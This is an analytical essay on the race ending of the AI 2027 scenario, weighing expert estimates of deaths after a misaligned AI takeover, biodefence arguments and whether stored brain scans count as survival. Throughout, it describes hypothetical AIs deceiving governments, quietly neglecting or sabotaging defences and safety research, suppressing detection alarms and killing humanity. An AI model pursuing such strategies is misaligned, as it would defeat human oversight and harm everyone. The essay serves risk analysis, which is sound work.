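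I find the kind of concern Greenblatt describes believable, but AI 2027 doesn't give Agent-4 much of it. The comparison with people's concern for insects allows for a little. Humanity spends more than a trillionth of its income on protecting insects, but most of that goes to saving species rather than individual insects, and builders don't route motorways around anthills. An AI with a similar attitude might prevent human extinction by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve, but kill everyone else.

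Consensus-1 would also have to get any concern for people from the AIs it serves. Agent-5 only serves Agent-4, so that concern would have to come from Agent-4 or the Chinese AI. Either could ask for human survival as part of their deal, since it would take few of their resources. Greenblatt now puts the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%. The chance that at least one of the two cared enough would be 58% if they were independent, but Demski's point about similar training applies here too, so the true figure would be closer to 35%.

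### Trade, distant buyers and keeping options open

People who expect AIs to trade with humans often cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky accepts the principle but says it compares trading only with not trading, and not with taking the other side's land. If a person can produce goods worth $5 a day from a plot of land and a robot could produce $50 from the same plot, the AI might gain by buying the person's goods, but it would gain more by taking the plot. Cars displaced horses in a similar way, because horses could still work but their work was no longer worth the cost of their upkeep.

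Greenblatt has more faith in stranger trades. An AI spreading through space might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. For example, a distant civilisation that had kept control of its own AIs might advance another AI's goals if it predicted that this AI would spare the people who made it. Greenblatt gives a 75% chance that such trades would make it worthwhile to keep people alive, provided that the AI cares about them and nobody offers more for something else. He attributes about 60% of his optimism to trade and 40% to AIs caring about humans for humans' own sake.

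Both conditions could fail. Other commenters point out that a distant buyer might prefer a frozen record of humanity, or a zoo, to living people who run their own affairs. A reader on Redwood Research's site gives only a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to keep people alive, and most of that chance comes from possible trade with aliens.

Another reason to keep people alive is that killing them is irreversible. An AI that wasn't sure whether they would be useful to science, or valuable to a future buyer, might wait until it knew. But it could kill them and still keep most of their potential value by storing information about them, and Consensus-1 does scan its victims' brains. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mostly expect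 a superintelligence just to kill people. They can't rule out that it would keep records of them, but they don't consider that a good outcome.

### Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates

If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and gives a 25% chance that everyone does. The overall chance that AI causes extinction is this 25% multiplied by the chance of a takeover, which he doesn't estimate. He counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years, so his 25% includes much slower deaths than those in AI 2027. He calls his analysis "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

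| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry hasn't already killed everyone | About a quarter of people on average |

The figure for industrial expansion starts from an 85% chance that AIs have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough. Together, these give people about a 70% chance of being safe from industrial expansion. He then raises this chance a little, because some AIs might care a lot about people and others might not want rapid growth. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people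 to die. This adds about 26 percentage points, bringing total expected deaths to about half of all people.

Greenblatt has since become somewhat more pessimistic. He now gives about a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of all people, and about a 25% chance of something that amounts to extinction.

Greenblatt's numbers depend heavily on trade. If an AI has a 35% chance of caring about people for its own reasons and a 75% chance of having enough to gain from trade, and the two are independent, the chance that it has neither reason to spare people is about 16%. Without trade, that chance is 65%. Someone who finds acausal trade and alien buyers far-fetched could therefore accept his estimate of how likely AIs are to care and still expect a patient, unrivalled AI like Consensus-1 to kill everyone.

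John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He has several reasons for thinking that a middling death toll is unlikely:

- People would fight back if an AI's industry began to kill them. They would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them.
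- Defences tend to hold and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then many more people die.
- An AI strong enough to kill half of humanity could probably kill everyone. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half.
- A rogue AI might not be rational. It could turn on people even at great cost to itself, so it wouldn't matter how cheap they were to spare.

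Levin's figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those in which humans stay in control, so they aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Levin says he expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. This figure follows if takeovers are exactly the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die. Extinction or near-extinction then makes up 29/37 of takeovers, or 78%, and if half of all people die in the remaining 22%, that adds 11 points.

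This calculation leaves out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If 10 of Levin's 63 percentage points were for such takeovers, expected deaths given a takeover would fall from 89% to about 70%. Much of the disagreement between Levin and Greenblatt is about whether a takeover could be bloodless, so the 89% figure partly depends on assuming an answer to the question they dispute.

Levin's first reason doesn't apply well to AI 2027, where people give Consensus-1 permission to expand and hardly anyone resists. The argument about overwhelming power fits better, because by 2030 only the AI's goals limit how many people die.

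The difference between the estimates matters a lot to anyone who mainly wants to know whether they will survive. If the chance of a takeover were 40%, Greenblatt's 25% would imply a 10% chance of extinction, and Levin's 78% would imply about 31%. Greenblatt doesn't think the difference should change what people do about AI, since humanity would lose control of its future in either case.

### Harms expects domestication

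Max Harms doubts that an AI in Consensus-1's position would need to set out to kill everyone. In comments for MIRI, Harms predicts that it would switch to tools more efficient than humans and put existing people through "hyperdomestication programs". AI 2027 compares its human-like creatures to corgis, which humans bred from wolves, and Harms suspects that the real change would go further. The resulting creatures would be loosely descended from humans, but an AI would have designed them for its own purposes.

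An AI could domesticate people without a surprise attack, and those who already do what it suggests might cooperate. But domestication takes much longer than killing, and people need land and food in the meantime. An AI that was completely indifferent to people would have no reason to domesticate them. Harms's prediction therefore makes most sense for an AI that wants something from humans, such as their approval, but doesn't care what they become.

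In the same comments, Harms describes AI 2027 as predicting a strong chance that all humans will be "(effectively) dead" within six years, and agrees with that prediction. Harms also expects that, when necessary, the AI would either tell people to kill themselves or have ordinary robots kill them.

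## Why the weapon is biological

In AI 2027, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in mid-2030. They spread unnoticed until almost everyone is infected, then kill most people within hours. Drones hunt down survivors such as submarine crews and people in bunkers.

Buterin begins his critique of the scenario with this scene and argues that the attack would probably fail. If it did, humanity's survival would depend on what else Consensus-1 could use.

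### Surprise, reach and intact machinery

By 2030 people can't defeat Consensus-1, but some might still be able to damage it. A submarine crew with nuclear missiles could destroy datacentres and factories if it had time to work out who the enemy was. An attack that nobody notices until it is nearly over leaves no time to retaliate, which would suit an AI that puts reliability first.

Disease also reaches people without the attacker having to find them, and it doesn't damage machines, so Consensus-1 keeps its factories and solar panels, along with everything people leave behind. Other ways of killing people lack at least one of these advantages.

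| Cause of death | Surprise | Reach | Effect on the AI's machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Almost complete, if nobody detects it early | Nearly everyone who isn't already isolated | None |
| Nuclear war | Minutes of warning | Most large cities, with many survivors elsewhere | Severe damage |
| Drones | Lost soon after the first attacks | Anyone the drones can find | Little, unless people fight back |
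| Industrial side effects | None, since people would see the damage build up for years | Everyone, eventually | Little at first |

Nuclear war would destroy much of what the AIs spent two years building. Industrial side effects would kill people too slowly for a story that ends in 2030. Even if the economy doubled every year, its waste heat would take about a decade to become deadly.

Drones come closest to matching disease. According to the AI Futures Project, the armies of 2029 have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them. But attacking eight billion people with drones would take longer than with a disease, and the news would spread during the attack. An AI that controlled the phone networks could delay the news, though probably not long enough to surprise everyone.

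### Whether disease could kill everyone

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. Disease has also driven a few species extinct, mostly amphibians but also at least one mammal, a rat on Christmas Island. But humans are far more numerous than those rats and live almost everywhere. Natural diseases also tend to face a trade-off between killing their hosts and spreading, although this is less reassuring for a designed disease.

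The most direct study of the question is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer, who led the study, explains its reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusions of the report itself:

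- Nuclear war: the report concludes that there is no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. Vermeer explains that even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- Disease: Vermeer calls this a plausible extinction threat. The report is more guarded, concluding that the team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely but couldn't rule it out.
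- Climate change: Vermeer writes that ordinary warming wouldn't kill everyone, but that deliberate mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report adds that it is unclear how an AI would help to bring this about.

Killing the last few survivors with a disease is difficult. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, an attack would have to kill all but one person in two million. Even a disease that killed everyone who caught it would not reach some people. For example, about a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica, and mid-2030 falls in the Antarctic winter.

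Vermeer's team thought that very high lethality was probably achievable, and that the main limitation was that some communities would isolate themselves once they realised a pandemic threatened the whole species. The attack in AI 2027 mostly avoids this limitation because it is a surprise, and people start dying before they know they need to isolate. Only people who were already isolated survive, and the drones are used to find them.

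RAND also considered such combinations, writing in a passage quoted by The Sociable that a capable attacker might realistically use several methods together. A disease might then not need to kill more than 99% of people, and a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing it
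- control of the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

By mid-2030 Consensus-1 has all four. It has decided to kill people because they are in its way, it runs the factories and much of the military, governments trust it, and robots maintain its datacentres. RAND's strongest reason for doubt is that the infrastructure an AI depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died, which is true of today's AI but not of Consensus-1. So the study gives good reasons to doubt that an AI would reach this position, but weaker reasons to expect people to survive if it did.

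*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligence wouldn't have to use only three methods. It also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population to gain control. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI has control, it can bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

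One commenter objected that this changes the question, since RAND was studying ways of killing everyone and losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier. That is a fair defense of RAND, but the Observatory's argument fits the race ending better, because there the AI gains control before it kills people, and an AI that already governs the survivors can make several attempts.

### The evidence on AI and biological risk in 2026

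Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. The race ending follows the second path, but most of the evidence is about the first, particularly whether today's AI could help terrorists.

In early 2026, this evidence was mixed. Transformer describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks with help from either a mid-2025 language model or the internet without AI. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical virology troubleshooting by SecureBio, another nonprofit.

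The companies had become less sure that their models were safe from biological misuse. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with stricter safeguards, but admitted that it didn't know how its test results translated to the real world.

More warnings followed in the autumn. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reported that scientists had shown AI could help produce novel viruses, and called for several layers of defence before the danger becomes undeniable. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of users hiding their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. In October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the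 threat from biological weapons. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a whole design task.

Scientists disagree about how alarming this is. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that AI company leaders warn of AI-designed weapons, while many scientists think existing safeguards are enough. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far benchmarks are from an estimate of real-world risk. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, according to a researcher quoted by Transformer, so it is hard to tell from them whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

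Little of this applies directly to Consensus-1, which doesn't need to help a novice in a laboratory because it has its own laboratories and robots and knows far more than any human expert. The important question is whether a disease like the one in the story is possible at all. According to Transformer, experts doubt that even the most brilliant virologists could now create a lethal, highly contagious disease that spreads undetected. Those doubts are about human virologists with present-day models, so they don't put a clear limit on what a superintelligence could do.

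The lack of attacks so far isn't very reassuring, because an AI that is waiting until it can win would have the same record as one that never intended to attack. In the story, people are less willing to listen to new warnings about AI-enabled biological weapons because the attacks predicted by earlier warnings never happened.

### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that people in 2030 would have much better protection than the scenario allows for. An outbreak grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average R0 when nobody is immune yet. Buterin lists three kinds of defence that would reduce it, with a rough estimate for each:

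- Air filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would cut transmission fourfold.
- Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, would cut it threefold.
- Even simple ways of strengthening the immune system in the airways would cut it by a factor of 1.5.

Together these reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of roughly 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, so an outbreak would shrink or at least stop growing. Buterin puts the total reduction at 10 to 20 times and thinks much larger reductions are possible.

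The full reduction applies only if almost everyone has these defences. Suppose a share p of the encounters that could spread a disease have all three protections and the rest have none. Then the average number of people each case infects is

R0 × (1 − p + p/18)

This falls below one when p is above about 71% for a disease with an R0 of 3, and above about 99% for an R0 of 15. Equipping only hospitals and government buildings would therefore do little to stop the most contagious diseases, although it could still protect the people inside.

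The threefold cut from testing also depends on recognising a previously unknown disease. Without that cut, the combined reduction falls from 18-fold to 6-fold. Buterin proposes equipment that reads genetic material in the environment and flags unfamiliar viruses. He argues that if enough places had it, a disease could hardly spread worldwide undetected, even if it caused no symptoms at first.

Research on civilian defence supports much of this. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), another RAND publication, examines three near-worst-case outbreaks. One is a "silent" disease that infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms, similar to the one in AI 2027. The paper concludes that physical defences are plausible using only ideas that people already understand. Its plan includes reusable masks for essential workers, cleaner air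 in essential workplaces, and daily genetic sequencing of wastewater from ten major international airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. A single government could afford the necessary investments.

These defences are meant to keep society going until drugs or vaccines are ready. Patel and colleagues deliberately assume a nearly ideal response, with a fast-moving bureaucracy and a public that follows instructions. Their study is therefore good evidence that the defences could work, but they don't consider a government that takes its advice from the attacker.

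Buterin thinks the technology in AI 2027 makes his case much stronger. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by the start of 2029, and by 2030 it lists tiny medical robots among emerging technologies. He finds it implausible that people would then lack a wearable device that could make and inject treatments for any new infection. He also imagines filters inside the nose and lungs, and immune systems that are adjusted automatically as soon as someone discovers a new pathogen. If people can upload their minds, they could also move into robot bodies and keep a backup on Mars.

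He admits that his biological defences wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones. But he doesn't think drones could win as suddenly, and he finds it easier to see how people would defend against them. He also accepts that a full-scale biological war would be extremely dangerous even with almost every defence in place, so he relies on the risk that an attack would partly fail to deter the AI.

Even a small risk might deter Consensus-1, because it gains so little from killing people. If sparing them delays it by a month, and so loses it less than a tenth of a billionth of its eventual resources, then a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything would outweigh the gain from attacking. But this applies only if a failed attack would put the AI in danger. If the survivors faced an army they couldn't beat, Consensus-1 would lose only some time and a few factories in a partial failure.

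### Who would build the defences?

In the online discussion of the essay, Demski objects that AIs would develop all these defences, and that the best AIs in this scenario are on the same side. If a defence would stop the takeover, the AIs could fail to develop it or produce a version that works poorly. Kokotajlo makes the same point about the wearable device, noting that the race ending has no aligned superintelligence to develop it. On this view, AIs that can cure ageing could also protect people from disease, but they might not do so.

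Davidson doubts that the AIs could neglect the work without being noticed. If people caught the AIs holding back, they might train them to stop, and the training might even remove the AIs' misalignment. The AIs run a similar risk when they sabotage research into their own safety.

Kokotajlo replies that the AIs wouldn't have to neglect defence in general. Consensus-1 could fund and publicise all sorts of impressive projects and leave out the few that would interfere with its plans. Some people would find the gaps suspicious, but they couldn't convince everyone else. Human governments leave similar gaps. Yudkowsky notes in the same discussion that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in fast defences, so a country's lack of filtered air in 2029 wouldn't look like evidence of a plot.

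The AIs could probably hide their neglect of some technologies better than others. Engineers already understand air filters and ultraviolet lamps, and could install and test them without help from a superintelligence. But people might have no way to check an immune upgrade that only an AI understood.

Early detection has a similar weakness even if people build all the equipment themselves. The plan by Patel and colleagues involves reading about 145 billion fragments of genetic material from wastewater every day, which only computers could analyse. By 2030 Consensus-1 would probably be running those computers. If it suppressed the alarm, people would see the same results as if there were nothing to detect.

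Buterin is right that the defences are feasible, but in the race ending people have little reason to demand them and little ability to check the most advanced ones. His argument is much stronger if people install simple defences before they rely on an AI to tell them which ones they need. Kokotajlo agrees that they would have more time to do this if superintelligence arrived more slowly.

Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about strategy. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep", making everyone harder to hurt, than try to find every attacker. Kokotajlo would prefer that too where possible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armor. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that safety depends mainly on the most powerful AIs being aligned.

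### A messier war

Kokotajlo concedes part of Buterin's point. His gut feeling is that what really happens will be "a lot less... clean" than the scene in AI 2027, because history is usually messy and chaotic. The team was under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He can imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive biological attack.

This concession affects how much weight readers should give the details, since the scene is partly a short way of saying that Consensus-1 wins. The commenter Cody Albert similarly suggests that the team chose a biological weapon because readers can easily imagine one. In this view, asking for the method a superintelligence would really choose means asking the writers to think like one.

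But Kokotajlo doesn't concede that people would survive. He thinks the situation is grim once the first superintelligence is misaligned and trusted by both its developer and the US government, because it is then more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position. Even if people survived the first attack, they could still lose the war, as in his example of France.

In a messy war, unlike in the scene, people would know who their enemy was, and some could fight from places the AI didn't control. The war might destroy datacentres or reveal a weakness nobody had known about. It would also give Consensus-1 a stronger reason to kill those resisting, since they would have become a real threat.

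### Whether another weapon would do

Once the robot army exists, Consensus-1 could replace the biological weapon with the drones that kill the survivors in the story. People would lose a fight against the drones, and most wouldn't resist. Consensus-1 could also take its time, since by then nobody can switch it off.

A drone attack would be slower and would give up most of the surprise, so it might be riskier for the AI, especially if humans still commanded any nuclear submarines. But a critic who argues that people would survive has to explain how they would defeat the drones as well as the disease.

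Buterin recognises this, so one of his conditions is that local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run the defences against both. Finnveden doubts that local police forces, even with their own AI, could compete with a national military that uses AI. He suggests that the military could buy AI from several companies, so that no single system commanded every unit. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could arm itself safely even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He doesn't expect it to, because this would slow the country in its race with China and because officials decided in 2027 that the AIs were trustworthy.

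In 2027 or early 2028, before the robots exist, the AI can't use them in place of a plague. But a successful plague would also kill the people who keep its datacentres running, so disease alone couldn't achieve what Agent-5 wants.

For a time, the AI may have enough robots to maintain its datacentres but too few to win a war. It would then struggle to find another weapon to replace disease, so good defences against disease might prevent an attack. Those defences would have to hold until people discovered what the AI was planning, because an AI willing to wait could respond by building more robots.

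## Stored brain scans, human-like creatures and what counts as extinction

While people are dying in mid-2030, robots scan their brains, and Consensus-1 stores the copies for future study or revival. The AI Futures Project adds in a footnote, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The repeated "arguably" suggests that the authors don't put much weight on the idea. But if it were right, most of the eight billion victims would be more like coma patients than dead people, and "extinction" would be a misleading word.

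By 2035 a memory bank also holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans. Bioengineered creatures, which are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like rooms among the laboratories that cover Earth's surface. They watch readouts of the research all day and excitedly approve of it.

### Four things that could end

People usually picture extinction as the end of everything human at once. The race ending separates four things that could end or survive.

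| What could end | What its survival would require | After mid-2030 | Could Consensus-1 bring it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biological species | Living members of *Homo sapiens* | Ended, unless the creatures count as human | Yes, from the genomes |
| Individual persons | The people of 2030, or someone who continues their mental lives | Ended, unless Consensus-1 runs the scans | Perhaps, from the scans |
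| The information needed to restore them | Genomes and sufficiently detailed scans | Survives, if the scans are good enough | It already has it |
| Human control of the future | Humans who can decide what happens next | Ended, with no realistic chance of recovery since about the end of 2027 | Only by giving up its own power |

Conservationists normally call a species extinct once its last member has died, even if its DNA is stored in a freezer. By that rule, humanity would be extinct despite the stored genomes. Consensus-1 could use them to grow new humans, but none would be the same person as anyone who died in 2030, just as identical twins are two different people although they share a genome. The new humans would also have no human parents, and would know only what the AI chose to teach them about human history.

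The creatures are a harder case. Many biologists classify dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf, and the two can interbreed. If the creatures were as close to humans as corgis are to wolves, a biologist might have to classify them as *Homo sapiens*, and the species would technically have survived. But if every wolf died and only corgis were left, few people would call that a good outcome for wolves. AI 2027 describes the genomes and scans as the "sole surviving artifacts" of an earlier era, so it evidently doesn't count the creatures as surviving humans.

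Control is the easiest of the four to lose without anyone dying. In 2029 billions of people are alive and rich but have no say in what comes next. Reviving the dead wouldn't restore human control, because they would live on Consensus-1's computers, where Consensus-1 could pause, copy or edit them.

Human control can also survive in a form that most people wouldn't recognise as theirs. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis warned of "conditioners" who could "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". The AI Futures Project gives this role to Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending, and to the Oversight Committee, which has between 10 and 20 members, in the slowdown ending.

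Anyone who forecasts extinction has to choose among these meanings. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after an AI takeover, which refers to persons. He counts people as dead if an AI scans and digitises them without their consent, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He also counts them as dead if it changes them into someone very different, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. Human-like beings that don't come from living people make no difference to his estimate. If people knowingly chose to turn themselves into something inhuman, he wouldn't call that extinction, even if the species ended.

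Nobody in AI 2027 consents to a scan, so by these rules the victims are dead unless Consensus-1 revives them into a life they would accept. However, Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of literally everyone, so reviving even one person into such a life would prevent it.

### Whether the robots could scan everyone

For the footnote to be true, robots must reach nearly every victim in time. Brain tissue begins to break down soon after death, so suppose they have one day to scan or freeze each brain. If the robot economy doubles every seven or eight months, it will have built about 46 million robots since the end of 2028. Each robot would have to scan or freeze about 175 brains that day, or one every eight minutes, working nonstop. With the fastest growth considered earlier, a doubling every three months, each robot would have about 50 minutes per person.

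Machines built for the job might manage either rate, but many bodies would be hard to reach quickly. Consensus-1 could give its robots more time by killing people over several weeks, but it would then lose the advantage of surprise. So "only a few" deaths looks optimistic even if you think a scanned person survives.

Storage would be much easier. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each connection took ten bytes to record, which is a guess, one scan would need a thousand terabytes and eight billion scans would need eight trillion. Present-day hard drives with that capacity would weigh around 200 million tonnes. By 2035 the AI has launched trillions of tonnes of material into space, so storing everyone's scan would take only a tiny fraction of the material it can use.

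### Would a revived scan be the same person?

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine that destroys his body on Earth while recording the state of every cell. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy remembers Parfit's life and believes he is Parfit. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, and others think Parfit dies and someone else takes over his life.

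Parfit then imagines a newer scanner that leaves the original alive. He can talk to his copy on a screen, and it seems obvious that they are two people, since neither feels it when someone pinches the other. This suggests that travellers who used the older scanner may not have survived, because the copy on Mars is exactly the same in both cases.

Parfit avoids that conclusion with another case. People have survived with half of their brain destroyed. Suppose surgeons could move each half of his brain into a different body, and each half had the full range of abilities. If only one transplant worked, he would survive. If both worked, there would be two people, and he couldn't be identical to both. But it would be odd to call this death, because a double success can't be worse than a single one. He concludes that what matters is that at least one future person has the right psychological links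 to him, such as his memories, intentions and character, even if that person isn't identical to him. On this view, being destroyed and copied is "about as good as ordinary survival".

Parfit thinks it doesn't matter what causes these links, as long as they hold. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contain the objection that causes sometimes matter. For example, you may care whether someone says a kind thing out of love or only to spare your feelings, even if the words are the same.

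Parfit's copy has a living brain, but Consensus-1 might run its scans on a computer. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks whether a copy run on a computer would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. Some theorists think that only biological systems can be conscious. They would say that a simulated brain doesn't feel anything, just as a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Others, called functionalists, think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious.

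Chalmers favours the functionalists. He imagines surgeons replacing a brain one neuron at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so the patient's behaviour never changes. He finds it much more plausible that the patient stays conscious throughout than that consciousness vanishes or fades. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron would have to make all the difference. If it faded slowly, the patient would be losing most of their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.

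He is less sure that the result would be the same person, because he finds good arguments on both sides:

- Suppose a scan leaves Dave's body unharmed. The natural view is that Dave is still the man in the body and the digital version is a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the body should turn the copy into Dave.
- Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to name a month in which he dies, so he seems to survive. It is also hard to see why doing the same thing faster, or all at once, should kill him.

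Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive even a sudden, destructive brain scan, the kind the victims in AI 2027 get, but he would hesitate before having one. He is reasonably confident of survival only if the brain is replaced gradually.

Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives a trip through a machine like Parfit's, and 31% that the traveller dies. Of those who think personal identity depends on psychological links, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who think it depends on the body or brain. The survey didn't ask about running a brain scan on a computer, and a philosopher could also doubt that the result would be conscious. Consensus-1 might avoid that doubt by growing a new body from a victim's genome and giving its brain the structure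 recorded in the scan, which would be close to what Parfit's machine does on Mars.

### A scan that nobody runs

All these arguments concern a copy that wakes up. In AI 2027's description of 2035, none of the scans has.

In Parfit's story, a radio signal carries the traveller's scan to Mars. If the machine there broke and nobody ever repaired it, the traveller would have no future experiences, however accurate the signal was. Parfit's view requires a future person with the right links to the old one, and a file isn't a person. His theory therefore implies that a scan that never runs is about as bad as death, even though it treats a revived scan as about as good as survival.

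The view most favourable to the footnote is "patternism". According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation*, memories, personality and the self are a pattern of information held in the body, not the matter it is made of. A patternist could say that a stored person still exists, much as a symphony exists while no orchestra is playing it. But people who want to preserve their brains usually hope that someone will revive them. Being stored also stops a person from seeing, thinking or enjoying anything, and a symphony loses nothing comparable when it goes unplayed.

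Part of this dispute may be only about words. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit compares questions about identity to asking whether some trees on a hill are a copse. Someone who already knows where all the trees are learns nothing more from the answer. Similarly, if two people know that the scans are in storage and that nothing is running them, one can call the victims dead and the other can call them suspended without disagreeing about any fact. But whether any of the victims will ever have another experience is a question of fact, and the answer depends on what Consensus-1 decides to do.

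Consensus-1 would have enough resources to revive everyone, but it might not want to. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive only as uploads, or digital minds, might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, far less than preserving Earth would. Chalmers doubts that even friendly successors would bother to reconstruct everyone who ever lived.

Revival might not be good for the victim. The AI might run a scan to study how people react to something, then reset it and try again. On Parfit's view, the victim would have survived, perhaps thousands of times, but in a condition that could be worse than death.

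### Descendants or tools?

The AI Futures Project doesn't say whether Consensus-1 edits human genomes to make the human-like creatures or designs the creatures from scratch. If it edits human genomes, the creatures are biologically related to humans and could be called their descendants, as corgis are descendants of wolves.

The creatures' ancestry doesn't determine their purpose, though. A corgi bred to herd cattle can also ignore its owner and chase a squirrel, but as far as the story tells, the creatures only watch and approve. They seem to exist because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. They may be conscious and even happy, in which case how the AI treated them would matter. But they are still tools, in the sense that the AI chose their nature to suit its own purposes and they can't choose differently.

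Some people would count AIs as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, compares AIs to children whose parents shouldn't expect to control them. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. On this view, Agent-4 is humanity's heir in the race ending.

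The scenario's last line partly fits the view that AIs are humanity's children, since it says "Earth-born civilization" has a glorious future, "but not with us". However, parents who are content to be outlived by their children usually hope to pass on some of what they care about. Agent-4 has kept very little of what humans tried to teach it. One part that remains is a drive for approval, which it satisfies with human-like creatures engineered to approve of everything.

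### How training could produce the creatures

The AI Futures Project gives a possible explanation in its account of how Agent-3, from which Agent-4 is trained, acquires its goals. Training first gives the model the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Later training uses long tasks, in which impressing and flattering people often helps. At first the model seeks their approval to be a better assistant. But reasoning this through every time uses computing power and sometimes interferes with the task, so training gradually removes that reasoning, and approval becomes a goal in itself.

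While humans are the only source of approval, this goal looks much like wanting to please them. The difference becomes clear once the AI can make something that approves more reliably. Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that one big reason people don't take cows apart for materials is that they can't yet make anything more useful than a cow from the parts. An AI with better technology wouldn't have that reason to keep humans.

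People would probably think approval from such creatures is worthless, because the creatures would approve of anything. As with kind words, the cause matters to people as well as the effect. Agent-4 doesn't seem to have this objection. Its training rewarded it for getting approval, and may never have taught it to care where the approval came from.

This is a reasonable illustration of how training can distort a goal, but the particular result is a guess. Agent-4 hasn't sorted out its goals when it designs Agent-5, so it might later decide that wanting approval was a leftover from training and never make the creatures. Greenblatt expects AIs that reflect on their goals to end up with less specific ones than strong preferences about the humans living at the time.

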